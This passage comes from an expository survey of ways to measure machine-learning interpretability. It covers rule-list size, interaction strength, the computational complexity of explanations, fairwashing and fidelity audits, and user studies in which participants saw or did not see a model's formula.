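Size also depends on how someone writes the model down. For example, a form might have nine yes-or-no questions and the instruction "answer yes if five or more answers are yes". A person can apply this rule by counting.

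The same model needs 126 rules, with at least 630 conditions in total, when it is written as an unordered set of if-then rules. Any rule that leads to "yes" must require at least five yeses, since otherwise it would also fit someone with only four. The only rule that can apply to a person with exactly five yeses is therefore one that requires exactly those five, and there are 126 ways to choose five questions out of nine. A decision tree that asks one question at a time needs at least 252 end points, because the people with exactly five noes need another 126.

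In *Explaining Confident Black-Box Predictions*, Yao, Levi and colleagues (2025) use this kind of instruction, which they call a checklist, because it is compact. One of their checklists predicts diabetes for anyone who meets at least three of four conditions: age over 60, a body mass index over 30, high blood pressure and little exercise. This checklist replaces four rules. One that requires five of seven conditions replaces 21 rules (the paper misprints this as 14). The disadvantage is that a checklist cannot give one condition more weight than another.

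Notation can also make an opaque model look small. If a rule may refer to the COMPAS score, the risk labels form a decision list with two rules:

1. If the score is 8 or more, report high.
2. Otherwise, if the score is 5 or more, report medium.
3. Otherwise, report low.

The total length is 2, compared with 5 for the re-arrest list. Reporting all ten scores in this way would take nine rules, so the coarser output also does better on rule count. But the feature called "score" still contains the secret calculation.

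A rule count can therefore separate a decision list from a coarse score only after someone has settled which features and operations the rules may use. Readers also have to understand those features. The experiments on new concepts show why this matters, since the concepts slowed people down even when their definitions were on the same screen, and COMPAS has no definition to look up.

### Measures of the function alone

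One way to avoid the problem of notation is to measure only how a model's output depends on its inputs, not how the model is written. *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) proposes three measures that require only feeding cases to the model and recording its predictions.

To find the number of features a model uses, they change one feature at a time in a sample of cases and check whether any prediction changes. To measure the complexity of a feature's average effect, they count how many numbers it takes to describe the effect with straight-line segments. For interaction strength, they add up the average effects of the individual features and calculate how badly this sum approximates the model:

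interaction strength = Σ (prediction − additive approximation)² / Σ (prediction − average prediction)².

The value is zero if the prediction is a sum of separate effects. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) instead counts the pairs of features that interact, meaning that the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other.

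Cutting an additive score at a threshold creates interactions that the score did not have. Suppose two questions each give one point for a yes. Changing the first answer from no to yes always raises the total by one. But if the company reports only whether the total is two, that change affects the reported result only when the second answer is yes, so the two questions now interact.

This effect can be large, as in the form with nine questions. Suppose the answers are independent and each is yes half the time. Changing one answer changes the report "five or more" only if exactly four of the other eight answers are yes, which has a probability of 70/256, or 27 percent. The nine separate effects together account for 9 × (70/256)², or 67 percent, of the variation in the output. The interaction strength is the remaining 33 percent, and all 36 pairs of questions interact.

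| What the form reports | Output levels | If-then rules needed | Interaction strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of yeses, 0 to 9 | 10 | 386 | 0 |
| Whether there are five or more | 2 | 126 | 0.33 |
| Whether there are seven or more | 2 | 36 | 0.67 |
| Whether all nine are yes | 2 | 1 | 0.98 |

The rule counts are for the smallest unordered set of rules with a default. In the top row, every rule must specify all nine answers, and the default covers one of the two most common totals.

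The two measures rank these four reports in opposite orders. Going down the table, the number of rules falls from 386 to 1 while the interaction strength rises almost to its maximum. In this example, coarser reports therefore look more interpretable by rule count but less interpretable by interaction strength. Yet a person who has the form does nearly the same thing for all four reports, counting the yeses and perhaps comparing the total with a cut-off. A person who sees only the report can't follow the calculation for any of them.

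Interaction strength also puts decision lists and trees at a disadvantage, because they usually combine features. The re-arrest list treats ages 18 to 20 differently for men and women, which is an interaction. Molnar and colleagues trained a tree with only two levels and three features on a superconductor data set. Its interaction strength was 0.22, close to the 0.25 of a random forest that used all 81 features. On two of their four data sets, an ordinary decision tree had stronger interactions than the forest. They acknowledge that the measures ignore a model's structure and can be large for short trees.

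These measures are meant to show when people can trust summaries such as a graph of each feature's average effect. If a feature raises the prediction for some people and lowers it for others, the average is misleading, and high interaction strength is a sign of this. The measures suit that purpose but cannot detect transparency, because a published model and a secret copy of it give the same predictions and so get the same values.

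### When a banded score becomes a short rule list

Coarsening can also reduce the number of features a model uses. Suppose a secret formula gives four points for an earlier conviction and one point for each of three other answers, and the company reports "high" for four points or more. The other three answers add up to at most three points, so they can't produce a "high" without a conviction. The full score depends on four features, but the label depends only on the earlier conviction, so the single rule "if there is an earlier conviction, report high" reproduces it exactly.

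Any model with a finite number of possible inputs can be written as a rule list, at worst with one rule for each combination of feature values. The list is short only when a few simple rules can describe each band of the score. This happens when one or two features dominate the score, or when the cut is so extreme that only a few combinations qualify, as with "all nine". The list becomes very long when many features have similar weights and the cut is near the middle.

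In such favourable cases, coarsening makes a model easier to explain, because the short list would fully describe how the label depends on the inputs. But someone still has to find and publish the list.

### Rule lists fitted to confident predictions

For most black boxes, researchers look for a short list of rules that approximately matches the model's predictions. They often begin by converting the model's probabilities into yes-or-no answers. Yao and colleagues object that a different threshold can produce different rules for the same model. The conversion also treats a probability of 51 percent like one of 99 percent.

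Instead, they use the model's ranking of all N cases, from 1 for the lowest predicted probability to N for the highest. A rule list here is a set of rules that selects every case meeting at least one of them. Its average black-box ranking is the mean rank of the selected cases divided by N. For example, if a list selects the cases ranked 14, 15, 16, 18 and 20 out of 20, their mean rank is 16.6 and the list's average black-box ranking is 0.83. The paper proves that this measure equals the share of selected cases that the model would label "yes", averaged over all possible thresholds.

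The experiments used six data sets, on subjects such as loans, diabetes and repeat offending, and the black box was always a random forest of 500 trees. Each list had at most five rules, with up to four conditions per rule, and was meant to pick out 10 or 20 percent of cases. Cases chosen at random would have an average ranking of 0.5, and the highest possible average for a tenth of the cases is 0.95. On average, the best lists achieved 92.6 percent of the possible improvement over random choice, and checklists achieved 92.3 percent. Lists built instead from rules that had to match the forest's yes-or-no predictions at a 50 percent threshold selected cases with a lower average ranking on all six data sets. For census data on income, the average was 0.70 instead of 0.94.

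A list can come this close to the optimum and still omit many of the forest's most confident predictions. For a list that selects a tenth of the cases, 92.6 percent of the distance to the optimum corresponds to an average ranking of about 0.917. The list would reach that average if its cases were spread evenly over the top 16.6 percent of the ranking. Only 60 percent of them would then be in the top tenth, so the list would miss 40 percent of the cases in that tenth.

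Rudin's objection to substitute models applies here too, because the forest may rely on different features than the decision list does. In the diabetes data, people with both heart disease and high cholesterol have an average ranking of 0.90, but the forest might rank them highly because of their age or weight.

### Fairwashing and the limits of fidelity

A company could exploit this gap between a fitted list and the model behind it. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) uses its title word to mean creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values. The paper shows that many rule lists can imitate an unfair black box reasonably well, and that some of them look much fairer than the original.

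They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. In census data on income, the black box predicted a high income 13 percentage points more often for one sex than the other. They found a rule list that agreed with the black box in 91 percent of cases but had a gap of just under 6 points. In ProPublica's data on repeat offending, the gap between racial groups was 17 points for the black box and 8 for a rule list, although the two agreed in only 75 percent of cases.

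Measures of size don't protect against a misleading decision list, because it can be as short and readable as an accurate one. High overall fidelity offers little protection either. Suppose a list disagrees with the black box in 9 percent of all cases, and all the disagreements fall in one of two equally large groups. They then affect 18 percent of that group, which is enough to hide a gap of 18 percentage points between the groups.

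An auditor who can run cases through both models can calculate fidelity for each group separately and see where the models disagree. If the list and the black box agree on all 300 randomly chosen cases, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that they disagree in less than about 1 percent of the population. The auditor should choose the cases, since Aïvodji and colleagues found that agreement tended to be slightly lower outside the group for which they had made the list. The auditor can measure the black box's unfairness from its own outputs, without the list.

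Fidelity is also easier to achieve when outputs are coarse. If a black box answers "no" in 90 percent of cases, a list that always answers "no" has a fidelity of 90 percent. If the company reported ten levels instead, a list with two outputs could match only two of them. A list's fidelity should therefore be compared with that of the best constant answer, much as a test of people's predictions should be corrected for guessing. Agreement on every possible input would prove only that the list correctly states which inputs lead to which outputs.

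### Letting visible rules make the decision

Fidelity is not a problem if the visible rules decide the case themselves. Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024), in *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, put a decision list in front of a black box. If a rule fits the case, it determines the output. Otherwise, the black box does. They measure transparency mainly by coverage, the share of cases that a visible rule decides. Coverage is 0 for the black box alone and 1 for an ordinary decision list.

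The algorithm builds the list one rule at a time. Among the rules that apply to enough of the remaining cases, it picks the one with the lowest share of mistakes, and it stops when the list covers as many cases as the designer wants. If the best possible list of this kind has k rules, the algorithm can find one with at most 4k rules, at least half its coverage and at most four times its mistakes, although it may need more complicated conditions.

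On 13 data sets, the hybrids were on average only 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the black box alone, while visible rules classified an average of 68.6 percent of cases. That share ranged from 12 percent on heart disease data to 99.9 percent on a version of the COMPAS data. On the COMPAS data, 15 rules replaced the neural network for almost all cases, and accuracy was 66.6 percent, compared with 66.8 percent for the network alone.

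Coarser outputs improve a model's rating under entropy but leave its coverage, the share of cases decided by visible rules, unchanged. If visible rules decide 60 percent of cases and a secret score decides the rest, cutting that score into three bands leaves coverage at 60 percent. Coverage changes only when cases move between the visible rules and the black box.

Coverage depends on what counts as a visible rule. A rule such as "if the secret score is 8 or more, predict an arrest" would raise coverage without revealing anything, so the designer has to exclude conditions that readers cannot check. Coverage also doesn't measure the length of the list, so Frost and colleagues report that separately. On one set of loan data, 28 rules covered 98 percent of cases. To understand a decision based on the last rule, an applicant may have to check that none of the other 27 applied.

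Coarse outputs also make it easier to design a hybrid with high coverage. Each rule gives the same output to everyone it covers, which may reduce accuracy only slightly if the output is just yes or no. But a few rules can supply only a few different probabilities, so if a lender needs a precise one for each applicant, the designer has to add many more rules or leave more cases to the black box.

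## Are transparent models easier to explain by computation?

Size matters partly because people ask questions about decisions, and a computer usually needs longer to answer them for a larger model. A refused loan applicant, for example, may want to know the smallest change that would have led to approval. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) propose measuring interpretability by how hard such answers are to compute. For a given question, they count one class of models as more interpretable than another if the question falls into an easier category of computational problem for that class. They wanted to know whether this measure agrees with the common belief that decision trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, and they don't claim that it is the right definition of interpretability.

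### Questions about a single decision

In this framework, every feature is a yes-or-no question. Every model also outputs yes or no, so differences in output coarseness cannot explain any difference in the models' ratings.

Take the form with nine questions that outputs "yes" for five or more yeses, and a person who has six. Barceló and colleagues study three main questions:

- What is the smallest change that flips the output? Here two answers have to change, which leaves four yeses.
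- What is the smallest sufficient reason? A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that fixes the output whatever the other features are. Any five of the six yeses form one. Four are too few, because the other five answers could all be no.
- How many completions lead to "yes"? A completion fills in the features that someone has left open. If four answers are yes and five are open, there are 32 completions, and 31 of them lead to "yes".

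The comparison covers three classes of models. A decision diagram works like a decision tree, except that branches can rejoin. A perceptron adds up weighted features and outputs "yes" if the total reaches a cut-off, so the nine-question form is a perceptron. The neural networks pass such sums through hidden layers before reaching a decision.

A problem is polynomial if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. Computer scientists treat such problems as tractable. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but no known method always finds one quickly. Most experts believe that none exists, an assumption written P ≠ NP. For a coNP-complete problem, one counterexample quickly proves that the answer is no, but there is no known quick way to confirm every yes. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is harder,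 because even checking a proposed solution can mean solving a coNP-complete problem. #P-complete problems ask for the number of solutions, and experts believe they are harder still.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the output | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is a given set a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
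| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The first three questions are easy to answer for perceptrons because each feature raises or lowers the total by a known amount. To find the smallest change, a computer ranks the features by how much they support the current output and flips them in that order until the output changes. For a decision diagram, it works backwards from the end points and notes at each branching how many features would have to change. Neural networks have no such shortcut in general because they can imitate any logical circuit, so answering a question about a network can require solving any logical puzzle.

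### What the ranking leaves out

The results support the common belief about neural networks, but they don't produce one ranking of models. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for perceptrons than for decision diagrams, but counting completions is harder. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting becomes quick for perceptrons if the weights are small whole numbers, as in the Pennsylvania sentencing scale, while it remains hard for neural networks. With such weights, a computer can go through the perceptron's features one at a time and count how many completions reach each total.

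The categories also describe how the worst-case difficulty grows with model size across a whole class of models, so they don't apply to a single model. A computer can easily answer questions about a neural network as small as the one in Slack and colleagues' experiment, yet people in that experiment did no better than chance on "what if" questions about it. Most of the questions are also easy to compute for decision trees, but nobody could read a tree with a million end points.

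The proposal also cannot be used to detect secrecy, because the computer receives the complete model as input. A weighted sum with one cut-off is a perceptron whether it is secret or published. If COMPAS turned out to be a weighted sum of yes-or-no answers, the version with two risk levels would get the same favourable rating as a form that anyone can download.

The answers also depend on which inputs count as possible. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) considers a decision tree that sorts small images into zeros and ones. A sufficient reason normally has to hold however the remaining pixels are filled in, even if the result is a picture of a cat rather than a digit. Excluding such images requires a second model that recognises realistic inputs, which can be a harder task than telling a zero from a one. The paper proves that explaining the tree then becomes at least as hard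 as explaining the second model, so a tree that was easy to explain can become hard to explain without any change to the tree itself.

### Decision lists fail the test

Decision lists, the standard example of a transparent model, do badly under this proposal. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) proves that no polynomial-time method can find sufficient reasons for them unless P = NP. This holds even if the reason doesn't have to be the smallest, only irreducible, meaning that dropping any feature would make it insufficient. A polynomial-time method does exist for decision trees.

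The difficulty comes from the order of the rules. A logical puzzle with many requirements, each of the form "at least one of these statements must be true", can be turned into a rule list. Each requirement becomes a rule that outputs "no" if all its statements are false, and the default output is "yes". A case reaches the default only if it meets every requirement, so the list can output "yes" exactly when the puzzle has a solution. If there is no solution, the output is always "no", and the only irreducible reason for it is the empty set. A fast method for finding irreducible reasons would therefore also quickly determine whether such puzzles have solutions, which is an NP-complete problem.

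The same effect appears on a small scale in the re-arrest list. A man of 19 with five prior offences meets the first rule, which uses his age and sex. But his prior offences alone are a sufficient reason, because the third rule would predict an arrest if the first two did not. The rule that decides a case may therefore be longer than the shortest reason for the output. A woman of 19 with two prior offences meets no rule, so she gets the default prediction of no arrest, without a stated reason. A sufficient reason for that prediction needs all three features, because the list would predict an arrest if she were a man, or 22, or had five prior offences.

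Anyone can work this out by hand for a list of three rules. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva trained 360 longer lists on 72 data sets, with between 6 and 2,055 rules each. They translated each list into a logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a program designed to solve such formulas. On a laptop, the solver found every irreducible sufficient reason for every case in the data, within half an hour per list. The average length of a reason ranged from 1 to 15.8 features. The researchers left out methods such as CORELS because those accept only yes-or-no data and produce just a couple of rules.

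The worst-case result thus exaggerates how hard it is to explain the lists that people train. The experiment doesn't show that those lists are transparent, though, since no one could follow 2,055 rules in order. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) analyze only models whose workings are fully accessible, and they too find that some explanations are harder to compute for sets of if-then rules than for trees. They look for limits that would allow quick methods, such as a cap on the number of rules or on the length of the explanation.

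### Whole models, ensembles and additive scores

An auditor may ask about the whole model instead of one decision. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) defines a global sufficient reason as a set of features whose values determine the output for every input. For the re-arrest list, this set consists of age, sex and prior offences.

Part of the ranking reverses when the question is about the whole model instead of one decision. For perceptrons, finding the smallest sufficient reason is easy for one decision but coNP-complete for the whole model. A feature with a small weight matters only if the other features can bring the total to just short of the cut-off, and checking whether they can is hard. For decision trees, the problem drops from NP-complete for one decision to polynomial for the whole model. It also gets easier for neural networks, going from Σ₂ᵖ-complete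 to coNP-complete.

This is because a model has only one irreducible global reason, while a single decision can have a huge number of irreducible reasons. Someone who answers yes to all nine questions on the form has 126, one for each set of five answers, which is also the number of if-then rules the form needed. To find the global reason, a computer can discard features one at a time, in any order, and always end up with the same set.

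That set may not be very informative. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) point out in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that it leaves out only features that never make any difference, so it often includes nearly every feature. They study a looser definition, in which a reason only has to make the output likely. Under this definition, finding an irreducible reason for one decision is NP-hard (at least as hard as an NP-complete problem) even for a decision tree, while the global version can still be found in polynomial time.

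Combining simple models can also make explanation much harder. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) study ensembles, in which several models vote on the output, in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* Even with just two linear models, it is hard to check a sufficient reason or find the smallest change. Suppose one model votes "yes" if a total is at least 100 and the other if the same total is at most 100. Both vote "yes" only if the total is exactly 100, and finding numbers from a list that add up to an exact total is an NP-complete problem.

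With decision trees, by contrast, both of those tasks take polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed, but they are hard if the number is unlimited, even when every tree is tiny. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise people who want explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. This makes explanations easier to compute, but a person would still have to read the deep trees.

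All these models classify cases, so the results don't show the effect of coarsening a score. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) comes closer, because it compares additive models that report a total with ones that report only whether the total reaches a cut-off. An additive model calculates a separate value for each feature and adds the values up. If each feature has only a few possible values, the smallest change and the smallest sufficient reason are easy to compute for the version with the cut-off. If features can take any value in a wide range, both become hard to compute when neural networks calculate the separate values, but remain easy when simple curves do.

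The cut-off makes SHAP's estimates of each feature's contribution harder to compute. Suppose the answers to the nine-question form are independent and each is yes half the time. If the form reports the number of yeses, each yes contributes 1 − ½ = ½, whatever the other answers are. If it reports only whether there are five or more, each answer's contribution depends on the others, so a computer has to take their combinations into account. For additive models with yes-or-no features, computing SHAP values takes polynomial time for the total but is #P-complete after the cut-off. Short whole-number weights make the second problem manageable, but the coarser version of a published form is still less interpretable by this measure.

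### The length of a sufficient reason

A short reason can exist even if it is hard to find, so *Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) separates two properties that the complexity results do not distinguish. It calls a model explainable if a computer can find reasons for its decisions efficiently, and interpretable, for a given number k, if every decision has a sufficient reason with at most k features.

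A decision tree with at most k questions on any path meets the standard, because the answers along the path fix the output. A decision list may not meet it, because the default output may apply only after many rules have failed. Cooper and colleagues prove that if all of a model's decisions have short reasons, a small number of different reasons is enough to explain them all. With yes-or-no features, 2kᵏ different sets of features are enough, which is 54 sets if k is 3.

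The form that reports "five or more" meets the standard for k = 5, because five yeses guarantee a "yes" and five noes guarantee a "no". A decision tree for the same form needs a path with all nine questions, since the answers may alternate until the last one. Trees are therefore not the only models with short reasons. Cooper and colleagues designed another kind, the nested k-DNF, which arranges conditions in k rows of k. Each rule takes conditions from the start of one or more rows without skipping any, up to k in total, and the output is "yes" if any rule applies. The first failed condition in each row is enough to explain a "no", with at most k conditions in total, because any rule that uses a later condition in that row must also use the failed one.

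On 11 data sets, nested k-DNFs were about as accurate as trees overall, but the differences were large in some cases. On the COMPAS data with k = 3, both were right about 65.9 percent of the time, and the nested k-DNFs reached 67.2 percent when they described the opposite output. On a data set of tic-tac-toe positions with k = 5, the tree was right 91 percent of the time and the nested k-DNFs at most 78 percent.

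The standard works for comparing models with the same two outputs, but not when the number of outputs changes. Suppose a company keeps the nine-question form secret and only decides how finely to report the number of yeses, and a person answers yes to six of the questions.

If the company reports the exact number, any answer left out of the reason could change it, so the smallest sufficient reason has all nine features. Suppose it instead reports one of four levels, 0–2, 3–4, 5–6 or 7–9. To guarantee the level 5–6, a reason needs five yeses to keep the number from falling below five and all three noes to keep it from rising above six, for a total of eight features. If the company reports only "five or more", five yeses are enough. If it reports the same thing about everyone, no features are needed.

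In general, a level that runs from a to b yeses needs a yeses and 9 − b noes, or

9 − (b − a)

features. The length of the reason depends only on the width of the level. In this example, the measure of interpretability is simply a measure of how coarse the report is at that point.

| What the company reports | Smallest sufficient reason | Features needed to make the report at least 75 percent likely | Smallest change that alters the report |
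|---|---|---|---|
| Number of yeses | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 0–2, 3–4, 5–6 or 7–9 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Whether there are five or more | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| The same for everyone | 0 | 0 | none possible |

The third column uses the looser definition, again with independent answers that are yes half the time. That definition is meant to fix the excessive length of strict reasons, but here it favors coarse reports even more. The two-level report needs four fewer features than the exact number under the strict definition and seven fewer under the looser one.

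Coarsening a model's output from exact scores to bands can never lengthen the smallest sufficient reason, because any set of features that fixes the score also fixes the band that contains it. Whatever the COMPAS formula is, the reason for a "high" is at most as long as the reason for a 9. Coarsening can enlarge but never shrink the smallest change needed to alter the output, because any change that alters the band also alters the score, while many changes alter the score without altering the band. A researcher who prefers short sufficient reasons will therefore tend to favour coarse outputs, and one who prefers small changes will tend to favour fine ones.

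But coarsening does not always shorten the worst case. If the company reports only whether all nine answers are yes, a person with nine yeses still needs a reason with nine features. This report has two levels, as "five or more" does, but it meets the standard only for k = 9.

### True reasons from a hidden model

A sufficient reason for a decision exists whether or not anyone discloses it. The owner of a secret model can disclose a reason for each decision and keep the rest of the model hidden. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) developed a method for this, FaithfulDefense, in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*. US law entitles refused credit applicants to specific reasons, but lenders fear that competitors could collect enough reasons to copy the model.

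The hidden model is a set of rules, and it refuses anyone who meets at least one of them. Suppose one rule refuses everyone with an income below 5,000. If the lender disclosed that rule to a 20-year-old applicant, a competitor would learn how the model treats everyone in that income group. FaithfulDefense adds conditions that the applicant also meets, so the reason given might be "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under". This is still a sufficient reason, since the model refuses everyone who fits the description, but it reveals the decision for far fewer people.

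The method adds extra conditions to the reason so that it covers as few people in the training data as possible, subject to a limit on length. The quickest version adds one condition at a time, picking the one that excludes the most people still covered. A general theorem guarantees that this excludes at least 63 percent as many people as the best possible choice of conditions. If a reason the lender has already given also fits a new applicant, the lender repeats it to avoid revealing any more information.

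Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three sets of credit data. A simulated competitor sent up to 2,000 invented applications to the hidden model, collected the decisions and reasons, and trained a copy. The reasons from FaithfulDefense covered fewer of the refused people in the test data than either the original rules or rules with randomly added conditions. On two of the data sets, the copies usually matched the hidden model's decisions less often when the competitor had received these reasons. The benefit was less clear on the third. In some tests, the competitor did about as badly as with no reasons. With enough applications, a competitor could still copy the model from its decisions alone.

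They also checked whether the reasons were true by counting false positives, where a reason fitted someone the model would have accepted. FaithfulDefense had none. LIME, a popular method that approximates a black box near one case, had false positive rates of 19.8, 15.7 and 3.3 percent on the three data sets. But the rules with randomly added conditions also had no false positives, and a reason that repeated the applicant's entire file would have none either. The test therefore detects false reasons but does not measure whether a reason is informative.

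Zhong and colleagues argue that the longer reason is faithful because the lender could have split the income rule into one rule for people aged 20 or under and another for everyone older, without changing any decision. But a 20-year-old who reads "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under" may wait a year and apply again, only to be refused for the same income. Zhong and colleagues would have the lender add a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but the applicant still would not learn from it that age had nothing to do with the decision.

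## What changes when people see inside a model whose predictions stay the same?

Computational measures of interpretability involve no users, so they cannot show whether seeing a model's internals changes what a person does. Researchers can test this by giving two randomly assigned groups the same cases and predictions and showing the internals to only one group. Because both groups get the same predictions, neither the coarseness of the outputs nor the model's accuracy can explain a difference in what the groups do.

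This makes the design the cleanest available test with people, but it tests the effect of displaying the internals. People who see a formula also have more to read. They may learn something about the subject from it, such as how much a bathroom adds to the price of an apartment, and they can use that knowledge even if they ignore the model.

### Apartment prices with a visible or hidden formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein et al., 2018) reports four experiments of this kind, with preregistered hypotheses and 3,800 participants recruited online. Participants used a model to help them estimate the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight features of each apartment, including its floor area, number of bathrooms, maintenance fee and distance from the subway.

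The first experiment had 1,250 participants and varied two things. The model used either two features or all eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. The two-feature formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The two-feature formula gives $1,015,000 for one bathroom and 925 square feet, which participants saw as $1.0 million because the researchers rounded every prediction to the nearest $100,000. The eight-feature formula kept the same two coefficients and constant and added terms for the other six features. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both formulas gave the same rounded price, so all four groups with a model saw identical predictions for them.

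After ten practice apartments, participants judged twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The table shows the average results for the first ten of these twelve, which had ordinary layouts.

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance of own estimate from the model's price | Error in own estimate |
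|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, formula visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two features, formula hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, formula visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight features, formula hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Seeing the short formula made the model much easier to simulate, but seeing the long one did not. In a later analysis, people who saw the eight-feature formula were significantly worse at guessing the model's price than the other three groups combined. Even people who saw the short formula made large errors. Anyone who did the arithmetic correctly would have come within $50,000 of the rounded price, so many participants must have estimated roughly or made mistakes.

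People who could simulate the model better did not follow it more closely. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had planned to compare the visible two-feature formula with the hidden eight-feature one, and found no significant difference in how far people's prices were from the model's ($155,000 against $151,000). That comparison changes both the number of features and whether people can see the formula. Among people given the same number of features, those who saw the formula stayed slightly further from the model's price, but these differences were not significant either.

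Participants would have been more accurate if they had followed the model more closely. Its displayed prices were off by about $165,000 on average, less than the participants' own estimates were in any group.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused people. The pattern was the same. When the model had two features, seeing the formula reduced the error in guessing the price it would predict from $20,000 to $12,000. With eight features, the error was $26,000 for those who saw the formula and $22,000 for those who did not.

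### Large mistakes on unusual apartments

The last two apartments tested whether people noticed when the model was badly wrong. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature formula adds $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms and predicts a price of $1,516,000. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price, but they were confident that the model's price was far too high. The further people's estimates were from that price, the better the researchers judged them to have detected the mistake.

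In both the first and second experiments, people who saw the model's formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not. The researchers had expected the formula to help, since it shows how much each extra bathroom adds to the price.

The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, while the formulas' predictions were about $1.2 million and $1.1 million. People with a model made larger errors in pricing it than people without one, and their errors were larger still when the formula was visible. However, the distance between people's estimates and the model's price did not differ significantly between visible and hidden formulas. This distance was an absolute value, so it did not distinguish estimates above the model's price from those below it. That makes it an imperfect measure of whether people corrected a price that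 was too high.

In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they saw the model, and then revised their estimates. The researchers calculated the weight of advice,

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|,

which is 0 for someone who ignores the model and 1 for someone who adopts its price. The average was 0.64 with the visible two-feature formula and 0.60 with the hidden eight-feature one, which is not a significant difference. With the hidden two-feature formula it was 0.55, so a modest effect of visibility remains possible. Presenting the hidden model's predictions as those of a "human expert" made no significant difference. This time, people who saw the formula were no worse at correcting the price of either unusual apartment.

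### Information overload and a warning

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons why the harm had disappeared. The first is information overload, in which a formula on the screen may distract people from the apartment, so they overlook the three bathrooms. But in the third experiment, participants had already studied every apartment before the model appeared.

The second is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their own estimate while their guess of the model's price was still on the screen. Those with the short formula could guess the inflated price more accurately, so they started from a higher number. Those without it seem to have assumed the model would adjust for the odd layout, and guessed lower.

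The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, removed that anchor by leaving out the guess. It used only the two-feature formula, and half the participants saw a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual. The researchers also added a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

| Apartment and message | Average estimate, formula visible | Average estimate, formula hidden |
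|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, no message | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet, message | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet, no message | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet, message | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people who saw the formula gave estimates about $110,000 higher for both apartments. Anchoring on a guess cannot fully explain this, because nobody had made one. With the message, the difference disappeared for the larger apartment and was no longer significant for the smaller one.

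These results are consistent with information overload but don't prove it. For the smaller apartment, the gap shrank from about $110,000 to $50,000. The test statistics imply a standard error of roughly $40,000 for that change, so it could be due to chance. The researchers also had no record of what participants focused on. Perhaps some people checked the sum, found it correct and assumed the price was correct too, in which case a warning could also have helped them.

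The researchers suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and showing the internals only on request. Evidence from medicine also supports asking first. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes research suggesting that users may rely less on mistaken advice if they commit to a hypothesis before seeing the output.

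### Bicycle rentals and control over the forecast

Many people are reluctant to use an algorithm's forecasts even when these are better than their own (algorithm aversion). In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested whether letting people see a model's internals reduces this reluctance. They recruited 300 people and analysed the answers of the 280 who passed two attention checks. Participants forecast hourly bicycle rentals using six features, such as the temperature and the time of day.

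The model was additive, and about half of the participants saw plots of each feature's contribution before the task. The researchers told everyone that the model was off by 80 bicycles on average.

They also varied how much control people had over the forecasts. One group chose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and not using the model. A second group had the same choice, but those who used the model could change each forecast by up to 50 bicycles. Both groups chose once, before a series of twenty forecasts, and those who declined the model never saw its output. The third group saw every forecast and could change it freely.

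Control made a clear difference: 73.9 percent of people who could adjust the model a little chose it, compared with 51.1 percent of those who could not. Transparency had a much smaller effect, with 63.9 percent choosing the model after seeing the plots and 60.2 percent without them. The counts imply a 95 percent interval of about −11 to 18 percentage points for the effect of the plots, so the results are compatible with no effect or a fairly large one.

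People who saw the plots were off by 108.8 bicycles on average, compared with 115.9 for people who did not. Their average error was smaller at all three levels of control, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants for a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect this small.

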